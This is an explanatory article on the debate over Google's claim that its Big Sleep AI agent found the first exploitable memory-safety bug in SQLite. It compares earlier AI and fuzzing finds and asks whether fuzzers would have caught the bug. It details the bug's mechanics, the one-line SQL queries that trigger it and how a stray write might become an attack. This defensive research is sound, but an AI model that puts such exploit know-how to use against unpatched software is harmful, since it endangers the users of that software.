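# Reception and criticism of Google Big Sleep's "first real-world vulnerability" claim

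## What Google announced and what the bug was

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google built to find security flaws in software. It is a large language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code browser and a debugger and choosing each step based on the results of the last. Google's Project Zero security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed it together. On 1 November 2024 they announced that the agent had found an exploitable bug in SQLite, an open-source database engine that many other programs use to store data. The bug was in a development version, and SQLite's developers had already fixed it. The announcement drew attention, and soon criticism, mainly because the team believed the discovery was the first public case of its kind.

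When Google made its 2024 announcement, Big Sleep was a research project with a single real-world find. According to *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), it now reviews new changes to V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, once a day, and found 45 vulnerabilities there from April to September 2026. Fuzzing, an older automatic method, runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer built for JavaScript engines found 37 vulnerabilities in the same months.

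### Two different firsts

Google Project Zero made two separate claims using the word "first". One was that the SQLite bug was "the first real-world vulnerability discovered by the Big Sleep agent". Until then the team had measured its progress on small programs with known flaws, so finding the bug was a milestone for the project, and outsiders had little reason to dispute this claim.

The other statement was about the whole field. The team believed that this was the "first public example" of its kind: an AI agent had discovered a "previously unknown" and "exploitable" memory-safety issue (a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch) in "widely used real-world software". The word "public" allows for finds that companies, criminals or intelligence services kept secret. "AI agent" excludes systems in which a language model only helps to set up a fuzzer, and "real-world"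 excludes benchmark exercises. "Exploitable" means that an attacker could use the flaw. The claim depends heavily on this word, because the same announcement credited Team Atlanta, a competitor in a US government contest for automated bug-finding, with an earlier and apparently less serious bug in SQLite itself.

Google's other posts made more modest claims. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (20 November 2024) described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL as "one of the first" that language models had discovered in critical software, and gave the SQLite bug as another example. In the OpenSSL case, the model had written and improved test programs for a fuzzer, so the claim covered more than discoveries by an "AI agent". In the summer of 2025, *A summer of security* said only that Big Sleep had found "its first real-world security vulnerability" by November 2024.

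Much of the press conflated the two statements or dropped their qualifiers. On 5 November, SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model sets world first* (2024) reported that Google had found an unknown vulnerability using artificial intelligence, "a claimed world first", in a sentence that did not mention agents, memory safety or exploitability. The headline of Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI* was just as broad, though the article opened by saying that the researchers had found "their first" vulnerability with a language model. Omitting "their" changed a first for the researchers into a first for anyone, which Google's own mention of Team Atlanta contradicts.

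Two other phrases in the coverage suggested a more dangerous bug. IT Brew (2024) and ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* both called it a zero-day, and ITPro's headline also described it as "in the wild". A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, though many people use the term only for flaws in released software. "In the wild" usually implies that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This bug never reached an official release and nobody is known to have attacked it, so it fits neither the narrower sense of "zero-day" nor the usual sense of "in the wild". ITPro did clarify in its second sentence that Google meant memory-safety bugs in particular.

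Some accounts stayed closer to Google's announcement. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* kept most of the qualifiers and wrote "possibly the first". The programmer Simon Willison linked to the announcement on the day it appeared. His *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) focused on the method and summarised the find without claiming it was a first.

### How the agent searched

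Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero had described in June. Naptime gave a language model roughly the tools a human researcher uses. A code browser let the model look up the source of any function and every place that refers to it. The model could also run Python scripts to make calculations or build complicated inputs, and use a debugger to run the target program, pause it at chosen points and inspect values there. When the model used a reporting tool to declare success, a separate controller checked whether the success condition, typically a crash, had been met.

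These tools greatly improved results on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark made up of small artificial programs. On its buffer-overflow tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's original evaluation and 1.00 with Naptime and ten attempts per task. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that such exercises always contain a bug, whereas a large part of real security research is finding the right place to look.

One way around that difficulty is variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from a known bug or a recent code change and searches for similar or related bugs. Google Project Zero thought this suited current language models better than open-ended research because the model begins with a definite theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". Attackers already did this kind of analysis by hand, and the team had kept seeing real attacks that used variants of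 previously found and patched flaws.

The team chose SQLite for its first extensive trial on real software. The researchers collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to the source code, and manually removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. They then gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commit's message and its diff, a line-by-line record of the changes. They asked it to review the current code for related issues that the developers might not have fixed.

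SC Media and SecurityWeek both described the starting point as an earlier SQLite vulnerability. That matches the general idea of variant analysis but fits the successful run poorly. That run started from commit 1976c3f7, which changed how SQLite plans certain queries. In summarising the old behaviour, the agent mentioned inefficient plans or incorrect results, but not a known security hole.

The commit concerned virtual tables. A virtual table can be queried like an ordinary table, but program code produces its rows on demand. Based on the diff, the agent flagged two planning functions, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, as the most likely places for a bug, because the commit had changed how they handled conditions in a query's WHERE clause. It read through the relevant code, then modified the test case that came with the commit and ran it.

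The program exited with an error because the test relied on a module called `tcl`, which was missing from the team's build of SQLite. The agent identified the cause from the error message and looked for a virtual table that the build did contain. It found several in the source of the SQLite shell, the command-line program for typing in queries, and chose `generate_series` as a starting point. This table produces a sequence of integers. For example, `generate_series(0,100,5)` yields 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100.

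A few steps later, Big Sleep had what it needed to write a query that reached `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`. When SQLite plans a query on the `generate_series` virtual table, that function calls the table's own `seriesBestIndex` function. The program crashed in `seriesBestIndex`.

The route involved some luck. Before the crash the agent had been "quite vague", in Google Project Zero's words, about the incorrect handling it was trying to provoke, and the bug it hit was only loosely related to the commit. The team remarked that human variant analysis often goes the same way, with work on one bug leading to another. After the crash the agent's explanation became much sharper. It worked out which column numbers would break the function and wrote a one-line query to trigger the fault on purpose:

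`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

All of this comes from excerpts the team selected. The team did not publish how many commits it tried or how many runs found nothing.

### An index of minus two

The bug is a simple arithmetic error. The virtual table `generate_series` has four columns, which SQLite numbers from 0 to 3: `value`, `start`, `stop` and `step`. Each row also has an identifying number, the rowid, which is not one of the four columns. SQLite marks a condition on the rowid with the special column number −1.

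While planning a query, `seriesBestIndex` checks each condition in turn. For an equality condition on `start`, `stop` or `step`, it records the condition's position in a small array called `aIdx`, whose first three slots, 0 to 2, are for these columns. It calculates the slot by subtracting 1 from the column number. The rowid's column number is −1, so the same subtraction gives −2, a slot the array does not have. SQLite is written in C, which does not check for this, so the program writes to memory eight bytes before the array begins (two slots of four bytes each).

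Project Zero's bug report, which Vulners reproduced as *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow Vulnerability* (2024), confirms the sum. The researchers compiled SQLite with AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches illegal memory accesses. In that build, the array's seven slots occupied bytes 32 to 60 of the function's area on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its temporary data.

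| Condition on | Column number | Slot (column number minus 1) | Write begins at byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| rowid | −1 | −2 | 24 |

AddressSanitizer reported a four-byte write at byte 24. This is a stack buffer underflow, an access before the start of a buffer on the stack. SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE both called it a "buffer overflow", which strictly means an access past the end of a buffer.

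The bug was also new. The copy of *series.c* that the Linux distribution Debian keeps for SQLite 3.46.1 contains a line that skips every column numbered below `start`, including `value` and the rowid. SQLite released version 3.46.1 on 13 August (SQLite, 2024). Nine days later, according to the date in the source code's comments, the developers improved the function to use conditions on `value`. The new code tested only for the `value` column, so a condition on the rowid now reached the subtraction. A later Debian copy of *series.c* restores the broader test and handles the rowid explicitly.

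### What the crash was

SQLite's developers put an assertion between the subtraction and the write to catch this kind of mistake. An assertion checks a condition that must be true at that point in the program, here that the slot number is between 0 and 2, and halts the program immediately if it is false. Developers turn assertions on in debug builds, which are used for testing, and normally leave them out of the release builds that users run.

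Google had given the agent a debug build, so the agent's query stopped at the assertion before writing anything outside the array, and its final report described an assertion failure. A release build omits the assertion and continues to the write. In Project Zero's tests of a release build, the four stray bytes overwrote the lower half of `pConstraint`, a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). The function uses this pointer to move through the list of conditions, so it follows a damaged address on its next pass through the loop. Whether the pointer sits in that spot depends on the compiler and its settings.

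The bug report on Vulners called the flaw "likely exploitable" because of what the researchers saw in release builds, a judgement critics later questioned. The announcement's use of "exploitable" depends on the same observations. The published part of the agent's run, by contrast, shows a debug build halting and a correct explanation of why it halted. The bug report also called the impact limited, because SQLite enables `generate_series` by default only in the shell, not in the library that other programs build in.

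ITPro reported that exploiting the flaw "was not trivial" and would have been hard for attackers. Google Project Zero had instead said that a human who read its explanation of the bug would not easily see how to trigger it. One line of SQL triggers the bug, but that does not show how much an attacker could do next, and the announcement did not include a working attack.

### From report to release

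The team found and reported the bug in early October 2024, according to Google's announcement. They probably reported it on about 9 October, because Project Zero gives developers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and the deadline in the bug report was 7 January 2025. The researchers had tested a development version of SQLite from 5 October. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they heard of it, within hours according to SecurityWeek.

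The next official release, 3.47.0, came out on 21 October, and SQLite (2024) lists the improvement to `generate_series` among its changes. If the 22 August improvement introduced the bug, as the code suggests, the bug existed for about seven weeks, entirely between two releases. That supports Google's statement that SQLite users were not affected, with a small exception for anyone who compiled the development code during those weeks.

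Google announced the discovery in a post eleven days after the release. The team reported that it had tried and failed to rediscover the bug by fuzzing, and it called its results "highly experimental".

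## Whether it was the first

Google's claim to be first covers only public finds in which an AI agent discovered an exploitable memory-safety flaw, new to the developers, in real software that many people use. An earlier find disproves this claim only if it meets all of those conditions. Several earlier finds meet most of them, and the closest is the SQLite bug that Google credited to Team Atlanta.

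### Team Atlanta's bug

Team Atlanta, a group with roots at Georgia Tech, built a system called Atlantis for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest for automated systems that find and patch vulnerabilities. *Re: AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results* (Ortega, 2024) quotes a mailing-list message about the August 2024 semi-final by David Wheeler, who worked with DARPA on the contest. All the teams worked on the same five open-source projects, including SQLite and the Linux kernel, in which the organisers had planted artificial flaws.

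Atlantis found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team did not know beforehand that SQLite would be a target, and no other team found a real bug. The discovery earned no points because only planted flaws counted.

The bug was in FTS5, SQLite's module for searching text. FTS5 uses a tokenizer to split text into pieces that it can index, and the "trigram" tokenizer takes every run of three characters. Users can set options for it by giving a name followed by a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. The code went through the list of options two entries at a time, treating one as the name and the next as its value, without checking that the value was there. This command supplies a name alone:

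`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

SQLite then read one entry past the end of the list, an off-by-one error. The memory block that held the list had spare room containing zeros, so the read stayed inside the block and returned zero. SQLite used this zero as the address of the missing value and crashed when it tried to read text there, an error called a null-pointer dereference.

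Atlantis also wrote a patch, which checks that a value exists before using it and reports an error if it doesn't. Building the software, writing the patch and testing it took about 15 minutes. SQLite's developers made their own fix on 6 August 2024. They also added checks to two other tokenizers because the code looked similar, but later removed them because both tokenizers already rejected unpaired options.

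Team Atlanta designed Atlantis to run without human help. Its language-model agents imitate how the team's experts audit code, with support from conventional analysis tools, so "AI agent" fairly describes the system as a whole. However, the team did not explain which component found the SQLite bug, so an agent's role in that discovery is less certain than in Big Sleep's.

### The objection on Hacker News

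A pseudonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued that every word of Google's sentence also fits Team Atlanta's bug. The commenter wrote that if either team had achieved this "first", it was Team Atlanta, which had also found its bug in a released version of SQLite. Another commenter, a former Google employee, thought the claim failed even on a charitable reading of its qualifiers, and called the announcement "glorified marketing".

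Most of the comparison is sound. Team Atlanta's find was public in August, and the bug was also in SQLite and new to its developers. The program read past the end of a list and then used an invalid address, which is a memory-safety issue, though a mild one. Google's claim specifies widely used software, which SQLite is, and does not require that users already had the faulty code. But a bug in a released version is clearly the better example of a "real-world" vulnerability.

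Mark Brand of Project Zero defended the "exploitable" distinction in a statement to IT Brew on the Big Sleep team's behalf. He wrote that a null-pointer dereference can crash a program, but that attackers cannot usually use it to take control of a system.

The code supports Brand on this point. Operating systems normally keep programs away from the memory around address zero, so an access there only crashes the program. Team Atlanta's bug also only reads through the bad pointer, to compare a character or two with the digits the function expects. Big Sleep's bug writes outside its array, which is more useful to an attacker.

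Team Atlanta's side did not argue over who was first. Georgia Tech published a news item on 13 November 2024 that presented Google's credit as recognition for the team. Hanqing Zhao, the doctoral student who wrote the team's technical account, was "thrilled" that the work had inspired Google. However, a university press office had little reason to challenge praise from Google.

### What "exploitable" means

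The Hacker News commenter had anticipated Brand's answer, arguing that a bug that only causes crashes is still exploitable by the standard of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS, which rates the severity of flaws, counts a loss of availability alongside losses of confidentiality and integrity, and an attacker who can crash a system makes it unavailable.

CVSS treats a crash as harm, but it rates a flaw's severity and does not define "exploitable". People also apply it unevenly. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2024-9143* (2024), a database entry for an OpenSSL flaw, scores the flaw as having a low impact on integrity and none on availability, although according to its description the flaw can crash an application.

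Google did not define "exploitable," but its announcement contrasted Team Atlanta's null-pointer dereference with the "more serious vulnerability" Google hoped to find. That contrast makes sense only if "exploitable" means more than able to cause a crash. Many security researchers use the word in this narrower way, for bugs that let an attacker run code or otherwise take control. Readers who also counted bugs that only cause a crash had reason to find Google's claim unfair.

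Even in the narrower sense, Google's evidence supports "likely exploitable" better than "exploitable". The agent's own report, as Google Project Zero quoted it, went no further than the failed assertion. Google staff judged what an attacker could do with the bug, both in the announcement and in the bug report on Vulners, which credits Sergei Glazunov. The word "exploitable", which separates Big Sleep's find from Team Atlanta's, therefore depends on human analysis of what the agent found. This does not refute the claim, which does not require the agent to have recognised the danger itself.

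The published code shows why the staff thought an attack was likely and what it would still require. The stray write puts a small number into the damaged pointer, which is the position of a condition in the query. An attacker has little control over that number and would need to place their own data in memory at the resulting address. SQLite would then read a column number chosen by the attacker from that address and use it to decide where to write next. This could plausibly turn a crash into control of the program, but Google did not publish an attack that achieved this.

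The commenter also made an argument that, if right, means neither team had found an exploitable vulnerability. To trigger either bug, an attacker must get SQLite to run a malicious SQL command, but an application's developers normally write its SQL. The commenter added that an attacker who can run any SQL they like can probably already do serious damage. A commenter made a similar point on Slashdot, another technology forum, under spatwei's *Google's Big Sleep LLM Agent Discovers Exploitable Bug In SQLite*. This commenter quoted a statement that every vulnerability reported in SQLite so far had required the attacker either to run arbitrary SQL or to supply a malicious database file, and could not think of anyone who used SQLite in a way that created a real risk.

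SQL injection is one well-known exception. In this attack, an application carelessly pastes a user's text into a query, and the attacker's text runs as part of the command. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a bug that lets an attacker go from such an injection to running any code is very serious. Vulnerability reports treat this route as realistic. For example, *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), from The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, describes a later SQLite flaw as dangerous where an attacker can inject SQL.

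A second reply named another route, WebSQL, a browser feature that let web pages run their own SQL, and linked to a 2019 article on exploiting an SQLite bug known as Magellan. An attacker also does not always need to write the query. Check Point Research studied how to attack a program with a fixed query using only a malicious database file.

These cases refute the general statement that attackers do not supply SQL, but they are weaker evidence for the seriousness of Google's bug than they seem to be. As Glazunov's report noted, SQLite's library leaves `generate_series` out by default, so an injected query that used it would fail in most applications. The bug threatened applications whose developers had added the extension and people who ran untrusted SQL in the shell, but only if they used the development code. Google's bug could probably have done more harm than Team Atlanta's where an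 attacker could reach it, but few attackers could have reached it.

### Ortega's OpenBSD bug

On 17 August 2024, security researcher Alfredo Ortega replied to Wheeler's message about AIxCC and reported finding a heap overflow in the kernel, or core, of the open-source operating system OpenBSD. Ortega reported using Mistral-Medium, a language model from the French company Mistral, to find it. A heap overflow writes past the end of a block of memory that a program has reserved while running. In a kernel, such a bug can sometimes give an attacker control of the whole machine, so Ortega's claim did not depend on how serious a crash is.

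The exact date of the find is uncertain. Ortega's message put it "almost 6 months ago", which suggests late February or March. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ortega had said on X that the discovery was made in April and the results came out in June. Either way, the find was public on a well-known security mailing list more than two months before Google's announcement. Wheeler (2024) replied there two days later that it was "even more evidence" that language models could find at least some vulnerabilities.

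In the Infosecurity article, which Kowatek reposted, Ortega called the claim "an honest mistake" and said such mistakes are common among academics, who often do not know what happens outside their circle. Ortega added that "they just needed to Google it."

Whether Ortega's find meets Google's conditions depends mainly on whether his program counts as an "agent". Ortega called it a "simple tool". According to Starlog's *Autokaker*, an unsigned summary of the tool's public code, it searches for bugs by sending source files to a language model and asking for vulnerabilities. The model gets results back and tries again only when it is writing patches. If the version Ortega used worked the same way, the model read the code and reported possible vulnerabilities, whereas Big Sleep looked up functions, ran tests and changed its approach after an error. The mailing-list message also contains no evidence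 that an attacker could exploit the overflow, so the find may not meet the exploitability condition either.

### OpenSSL and the AI-written fuzzing harness

Ortega also pointed to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google project that uses language models to improve fuzzing. It reported the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2024-9143 on 16 September 2024, about three weeks before Big Sleep's find. OpenSSL (2024) published an advisory on 16 October.

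The flaw affected low-level OpenSSL functions for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common form of encryption. If an application passed these functions certain invalid values from an untrusted source, OpenSSL could read or write outside an array. OpenSSL's developers could not easily rule out the possibility that an attacker could use this to run code. They still rated the severity as low because the formats applications normally use for these values, including the one in website certificates, cannot represent the dangerous ones.

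The OpenSSL flaw was about as exploitable as Big Sleep's bug. It could corrupt memory and might give an attacker control, but few real applications exposed it. Unlike Big Sleep's bug, it was in released software, and Google thought it had probably been there for two decades.

The difference is in how Google found the OpenSSL flaw. A language model wrote the fuzzing harness, the small program that determines which code a fuzzer can reach, and the fuzzer then found the bug by running the harness on many inputs. The model could also correct compilation errors, repair a harness after a trial run and help sort real bugs from false alarms, but it followed a sequence of steps set by Google's engineers. In its post of 20 November, the fuzzing team listed among its future plans an "agent-based architecture", in which the model plans its own steps and uses tools such as debuggers, so by Google's definition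 an agent did not find the OpenSSL flaw.

The distinction is reasonable but narrow. Someone asking whether language models had already helped find serious bugs in important software would have counted the OpenSSL flaw, as Google did in its post about fuzzing.

### Tools for other kinds of bugs

Other tools had found vulnerabilities unrelated to memory. Claburn reported in *Open source LLM tool primed to sniff out Python zero-days* that Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati of the security company Protect AI presented Vulnhuntr at a conference in Italy on 19 October 2024. Vulnhuntr looks for files in a Python project that are likely to handle input from remote users and has Anthropic's Claude examine them. Aitel (2024) explained in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* that Vulnhuntr gives the model small, relevant pieces of code along the path from a user's input to the program's output.

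Whether Vulnhuntr counts as an agent is debatable, because it works in several steps but follows a largely fixed procedure. It does better than Big Sleep on exploitability, since it supplies a sample exploit for each flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024). However, its targets rule it out as an earlier discoverer of memory-safety flaws. It analyzes Python code, and Python largely manages memory for the programmer. The flaws Cyber Security News listed were of other kinds, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page.

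The start-up ZeroPath also published its claim three days before Google. Karger (2024) wrote in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* that the company's tool had found critical flaws since July in projects owned by Netflix, Salesforce and Hulu. The examples included ways to run code remotely and to get past a login. This is a company's account of its own product, and the kinds of flaw it names are not memory-safety bugs.

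According to ITPro, Google acknowledged that AI had found other kinds of bugs before. The qualifier "memory-safety" therefore meaningfully limits Google's claim to be first, and makes the achievement smaller than many headlines suggested.

### Mayhem and the meaning of "AI"

One Hacker News commenter pointed much further back, to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier DARPA contest for automated hacking systems. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, took first place. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers the methods behind Mayhem and another winning system, Mechanical Phish, including fuzzing and symbolic execution. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* explains that symbolic execution tracks how a program uses its input and solves equations to find new inputs that make it behave differently.

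By 2012, before the contest, Mayhem had found and demonstrated 29 exploitable vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented. Those demonstrations are stronger evidence of exploitability than anything Google published about the SQLite bug.

Mayhem did not use a language model. In November 2024, "AI agent" usually meant a system built around one, and Google's announcement was clearly about such systems. But the claim itself does not mention language models, and automated reasoning has long been a branch of AI. A reader who applied this older, broader meaning of AI would conclude that Mayhem preceded Big Sleep by more than a decade.

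### Which readings hold

The table compares these finds with the conditions in Google's sentence. It leaves out "previously unknown" because each tool had found at least one new flaw.

| Find | Public by | AI agent | Memory-safety issue | Exploitable | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 1 November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Likely, but no published attack | SQLite, development version |
| Team Atlanta | August 2024 | Probably | Yes | Crash only | SQLite, reportedly a released version |
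| Ortega | August 2024 at the latest | Probably not | Yes | Not shown | OpenBSD |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 16 October 2024 | No | Yes | Possibly, in unusual applications | OpenSSL, released versions |
| Vulnhuntr | 19 October 2024 | Arguable | No | Yes, with sample exploits | Python projects |
| Mayhem | 2012 | Only in a broad sense | Yes | Yes, demonstrated | Linux and Windows programs |

Many headlines falsely said that AI had found a real vulnerability for the first time. If a crash is enough to make a bug exploitable, and an agent was behind Team Atlanta's find, then Team Atlanta came first and Google's actual claim is also false. The claim also fails if "exploitable" requires a working attack, because Big Sleep's bug does not meet that standard.

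The claim holds on a reading between these extremes, which is probably the one Google intended. On this reading, an "agent" is a language model that chooses its own steps, and an "exploitable" bug is one that an attacker could plausibly use to take control. None of the earlier finds clearly meets both conditions. Ortega's comes closest, and would qualify months before Google's if "agent" were defined more loosely and the OpenBSD overflow were proven exploitable.

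## Whether fuzzing would have found it

People had been fuzzing SQLite for about ten years when Big Sleep found a bug in it that one short line of SQL triggers. Google's researchers therefore asked why fuzzing had not caught it first. Part of the answer may be that the fuzzers already in use never ran the faulty code. That leaves open whether a fuzzer aimed at that code would have found the bug.

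### Gaps in the existing set-ups

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes the latest code of many open-source projects, could not reach the faulty function because its harness was built without the `generate_series` extension. A second harness, `fuzzershell.c`, contained an older copy of the function from before the mistake. Google Project Zero also found a configuration that would have worked, in a collection of files for the fuzzer AFL. It tested the SQLite shell, the same program that Google had given the agent, but it seemed to the team that few people used it.

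That impression is plausible. The written instructions in SQLite's AFL repository explain how to fuzz with `fuzzershell.c`, but the shell configuration consists only of scripts and sample inputs. According to SQLite's description of its testing, the developers had also dropped AFL from their standard tests in July 2019, when better fuzzers replaced it.

One of the newer fuzzers is dbsqlfuzz, which alters the SQL and the database file together. The developers keep it running on about 16 processor cores against the newest code, and it tries about 500 million inputs a day. At that rate it would have tried more than 20 billion during the seven weeks the bug existed. Google did not explain why dbsqlfuzz missed the bug. The most likely reason is that its build also lacked `generate_series`, which SQLite's library leaves out by default, but the fuzzer is proprietary and the developers' description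 does not list the extensions it covers.

OSS-Fuzz therefore missed the bug at least partly because its build did not include the extension. It still occasionally finds bugs in SQLite's new development code, where Big Sleep found this one, so it might have found the bug if the extension had been included.

### The 150 CPU-hour experiment

To test how likely fuzzing was to find the bug, Google's team tried to rediscover it with the fuzzer AFL. They checked that the corpus, the set of sample inputs from which a fuzzer starts, contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, then followed SQLite's instructions to fuzz the shell. After 150 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is one processor core working for an hour), AFL had not found the bug.

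The team then made the task easier, for example by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary, a list of words the fuzzer can insert into its inputs. This did not solve the problem either. The team concluded that AFL could find the bug quickly only if the corpus already held an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

AFL makes random changes to its inputs and records which parts of the program each new input runs. When an input runs new code, or runs a loop a different number of times, AFL keeps it and changes it further. This guidance, called code coverage, lets the fuzzer approach a deeply buried bug in small steps, as long as each step makes the program do something new.

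The `generate_series` bug has few intermediate steps that add new coverage. A condition on the rowid takes the same path through the faulty function as a condition on `start`, except that the subtraction gives −2 instead of 0. Suppose the corpus contains one query that uses `generate_series` and another with a condition on the rowid of an ordinary table. Together they already run nearly all the code involved, so an input halfway to combining them adds little new coverage, and AFL is unlikely to keep it. AFL therefore has to produce the combination largely by luck.

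The fuzzer also has to produce valid SQL. AFL changes text without knowing the language's grammar, so SQLite's parser rejects most of the results. Liang, Liu and Hu explain in *Detecting Logical Bugs of DBMS with Coverage-based Guidance* that coverage guidance can make this worse. Invalid queries run error-handling code that is new to the fuzzer, so it keeps them and produces more invalid queries from them. On SQLite, only about 30% of the queries from Squirrel, a fuzzer designed for databases, were valid, compared with more than 80% from SQLancer, which builds queries from rules.

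### What the experiment can support

The experiment is good evidence that the bug was hard for AFL to find, even with the right program and keywords, but much weaker evidence that the agent was more efficient. Google did not report how much computing the agent used, including on runs that found nothing, and the agent started from commits that the team had already filtered.

Google also did not say how many trials it ran. Fuzzing depends on chance, so one run may miss a bug that the next finds. Liang and colleagues ran each tool five times for 72 hours in each of their main comparisons. The 150 CPU-hours are also little fuzzing by SQLite's standards, since dbsqlfuzz, which usually runs on 16 cores, would use that much in less than ten hours.

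Google's post compared the result with an earlier success by the fuzzer AFL. AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, reported in *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015) that it had produced 22 crashing inputs for about half an hour of human work. Zalewski spent five minutes of that making a dictionary of SQL keywords, and the first run started from a single sample query. A second run started from about 550 short files from SQLite's own tests and quickly found many more faults. In *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)*, Zalewski (2015) singled out three of the bugs and called the other 19 "probably less interesting", partly because some could only crash the program.

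The SQLite bug was only weeks old, so earlier fuzzing could not have removed it. Google suggested that AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite after years of fuzzing, which is a reasonable explanation of why AFL no longer finds old bugs there, but not of why it missed this one. The lack of guidance from coverage is a better explanation. The crash in Big Sleep's report was a failed assertion, as were most of AFL's past finds in SQLite, so the bug was not of a kind that AFL generally misses.

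### Static analysis as the baseline

One Hacker News commenter called fuzzing "a terrible point of comparison" because fuzzers are slow and use a lot of computing power. The commenter thought Google should have compared the agent with static analysers such as Infer, which examine source code without running it.

*About vulnerabilities in SQLite native code* (lappland, 2022), a post on SQLite's forum, had already reported the results of running Infer on SQLite 3.37.0. Infer gave 136 warnings: 85 about variables that might not have been set, 33 about stored values that the program never used, and 18 about possible null pointers. None concerned a write outside an array. One warning was apparently in the code of `generate_series`, but it was only about an unused value.

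Larry Brasfield, who replied on the forum, checked the first warning about the shell and found that it was wrong because Infer had not recognised that a loop beginning `while( 1 )` always runs at least once. He did not check the others. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, replied that such warnings are "more often than not" wrong. According to SQLite's description of its testing, attempts to silence compiler and analyser warnings have introduced more bugs than static analysis has found.

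This is only indirect evidence against the commenter's suggestion. The scan predates the bug by more than two years, and the post does not show whether Infer was set to look for array errors. An analyser could in principle have caught the bug, but it would have needed to work out that a column number set elsewhere in SQLite could be −1 and then follow that number into the extension. The assertion could have prevented this, because many analysers assume that asserted conditions are true, and this one ruled out a negative slot number.

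Still, the commenter was right that Google left out an obvious comparison. Running an analyser on the faulty version would have taken little effort, and Google does not mention trying it in the announcement. Nobody outside Google seems to have published an attempt to rediscover the bug, by static analysis or by fuzzing.

### Google's concession

Google conceded in the announcement that a "target-specific fuzzer", one built for a particular program or input format, would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities. For SQLite, this could be a grammar-based fuzzer, which builds queries from the rules of SQL and so wastes far fewer attempts on invalid text.

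Grammar-based fuzzers had found bugs in SQLite the year before. Maik (2023), in *Assertion violation, Segmentation Fault, and Heap Buffer Overflow*, reported the results of testing such fuzzers on the SQLite shell at the University of Stuttgart. Hipp traced the nine test scripts to three problems: a mistaken assertion with no effect on ordinary users, a read past the end of a buffer in the shell, and a memory error in SQLite's core. The memory error affected versions 3.39.0 to 3.41.1 and appeared when a query had more than 64 items in both its `SELECT DISTINCT` and `ORDER BY` lists. Unlike Big Sleep's bug, it was in released software and in the library that other programs include.

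A similar fuzzer could probably have found the `generate_series` bug quickly if its rules included that table and the rowid. Suppose, for illustration, that it built simple one-condition queries by choosing at random from 100 tables and 100 columns. It would pair the two about once in 10,000 queries. At 400 queries a second, the speed of one copy of dbsqlfuzz, that pairing would take about 25 seconds on average.

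But someone must first think to include the table, and nobody had done so in the OSS-Fuzz harness. Big Sleep chose `generate_series` by itself after reading the shell's source code. That saved human effort, which a comparison of computing time leaves out.

The concession also reveals a gap in Google's experiment. According to the SQLite project, Google's Chromium team maintains its own SQLite fuzzer that takes the structure of SQL into account. Google's announcement does not mention a test with this fuzzer, which would have been a fairer comparison than AFL.

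### What later experience with Firefox adds

By 2026, developers had many more bugs with which to compare the strengths of language models and fuzzers. Some of the best evidence comes from Firefox, which Mozilla had fuzzed for years. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes bugs that Anthropic's researchers found with the company's Claude model. A number of the less serious ones were failed assertions of the kind that fuzzers usually find. Others were logic errors that fuzzing had not uncovered.

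One later find resembles the SQLite case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a bug that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a very small test case adds more than 65,535 rows to an HTML table and overflows a 16-bit field. Coverage probably gives little guidance here too, because adding another row mostly runs the same code again. Other bugs allowed an escape from the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox handles web pages. Mozilla considers such bugs "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing".

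A Mozilla developer who had fixed some of the bugs, posting on Hacker News as IainIreland, offered a tentative explanation. A language model starts by reading the code and looks for ways to make the programmer's assumptions false. A fuzzer can try far more possibilities, but a model is better at choosing promising ones. Another commenter, mccr8, gave the example of code that runs only if the input contains a correct checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data. A fuzzer rarely hits the right number by chance, but a model can read the code and calculate it.

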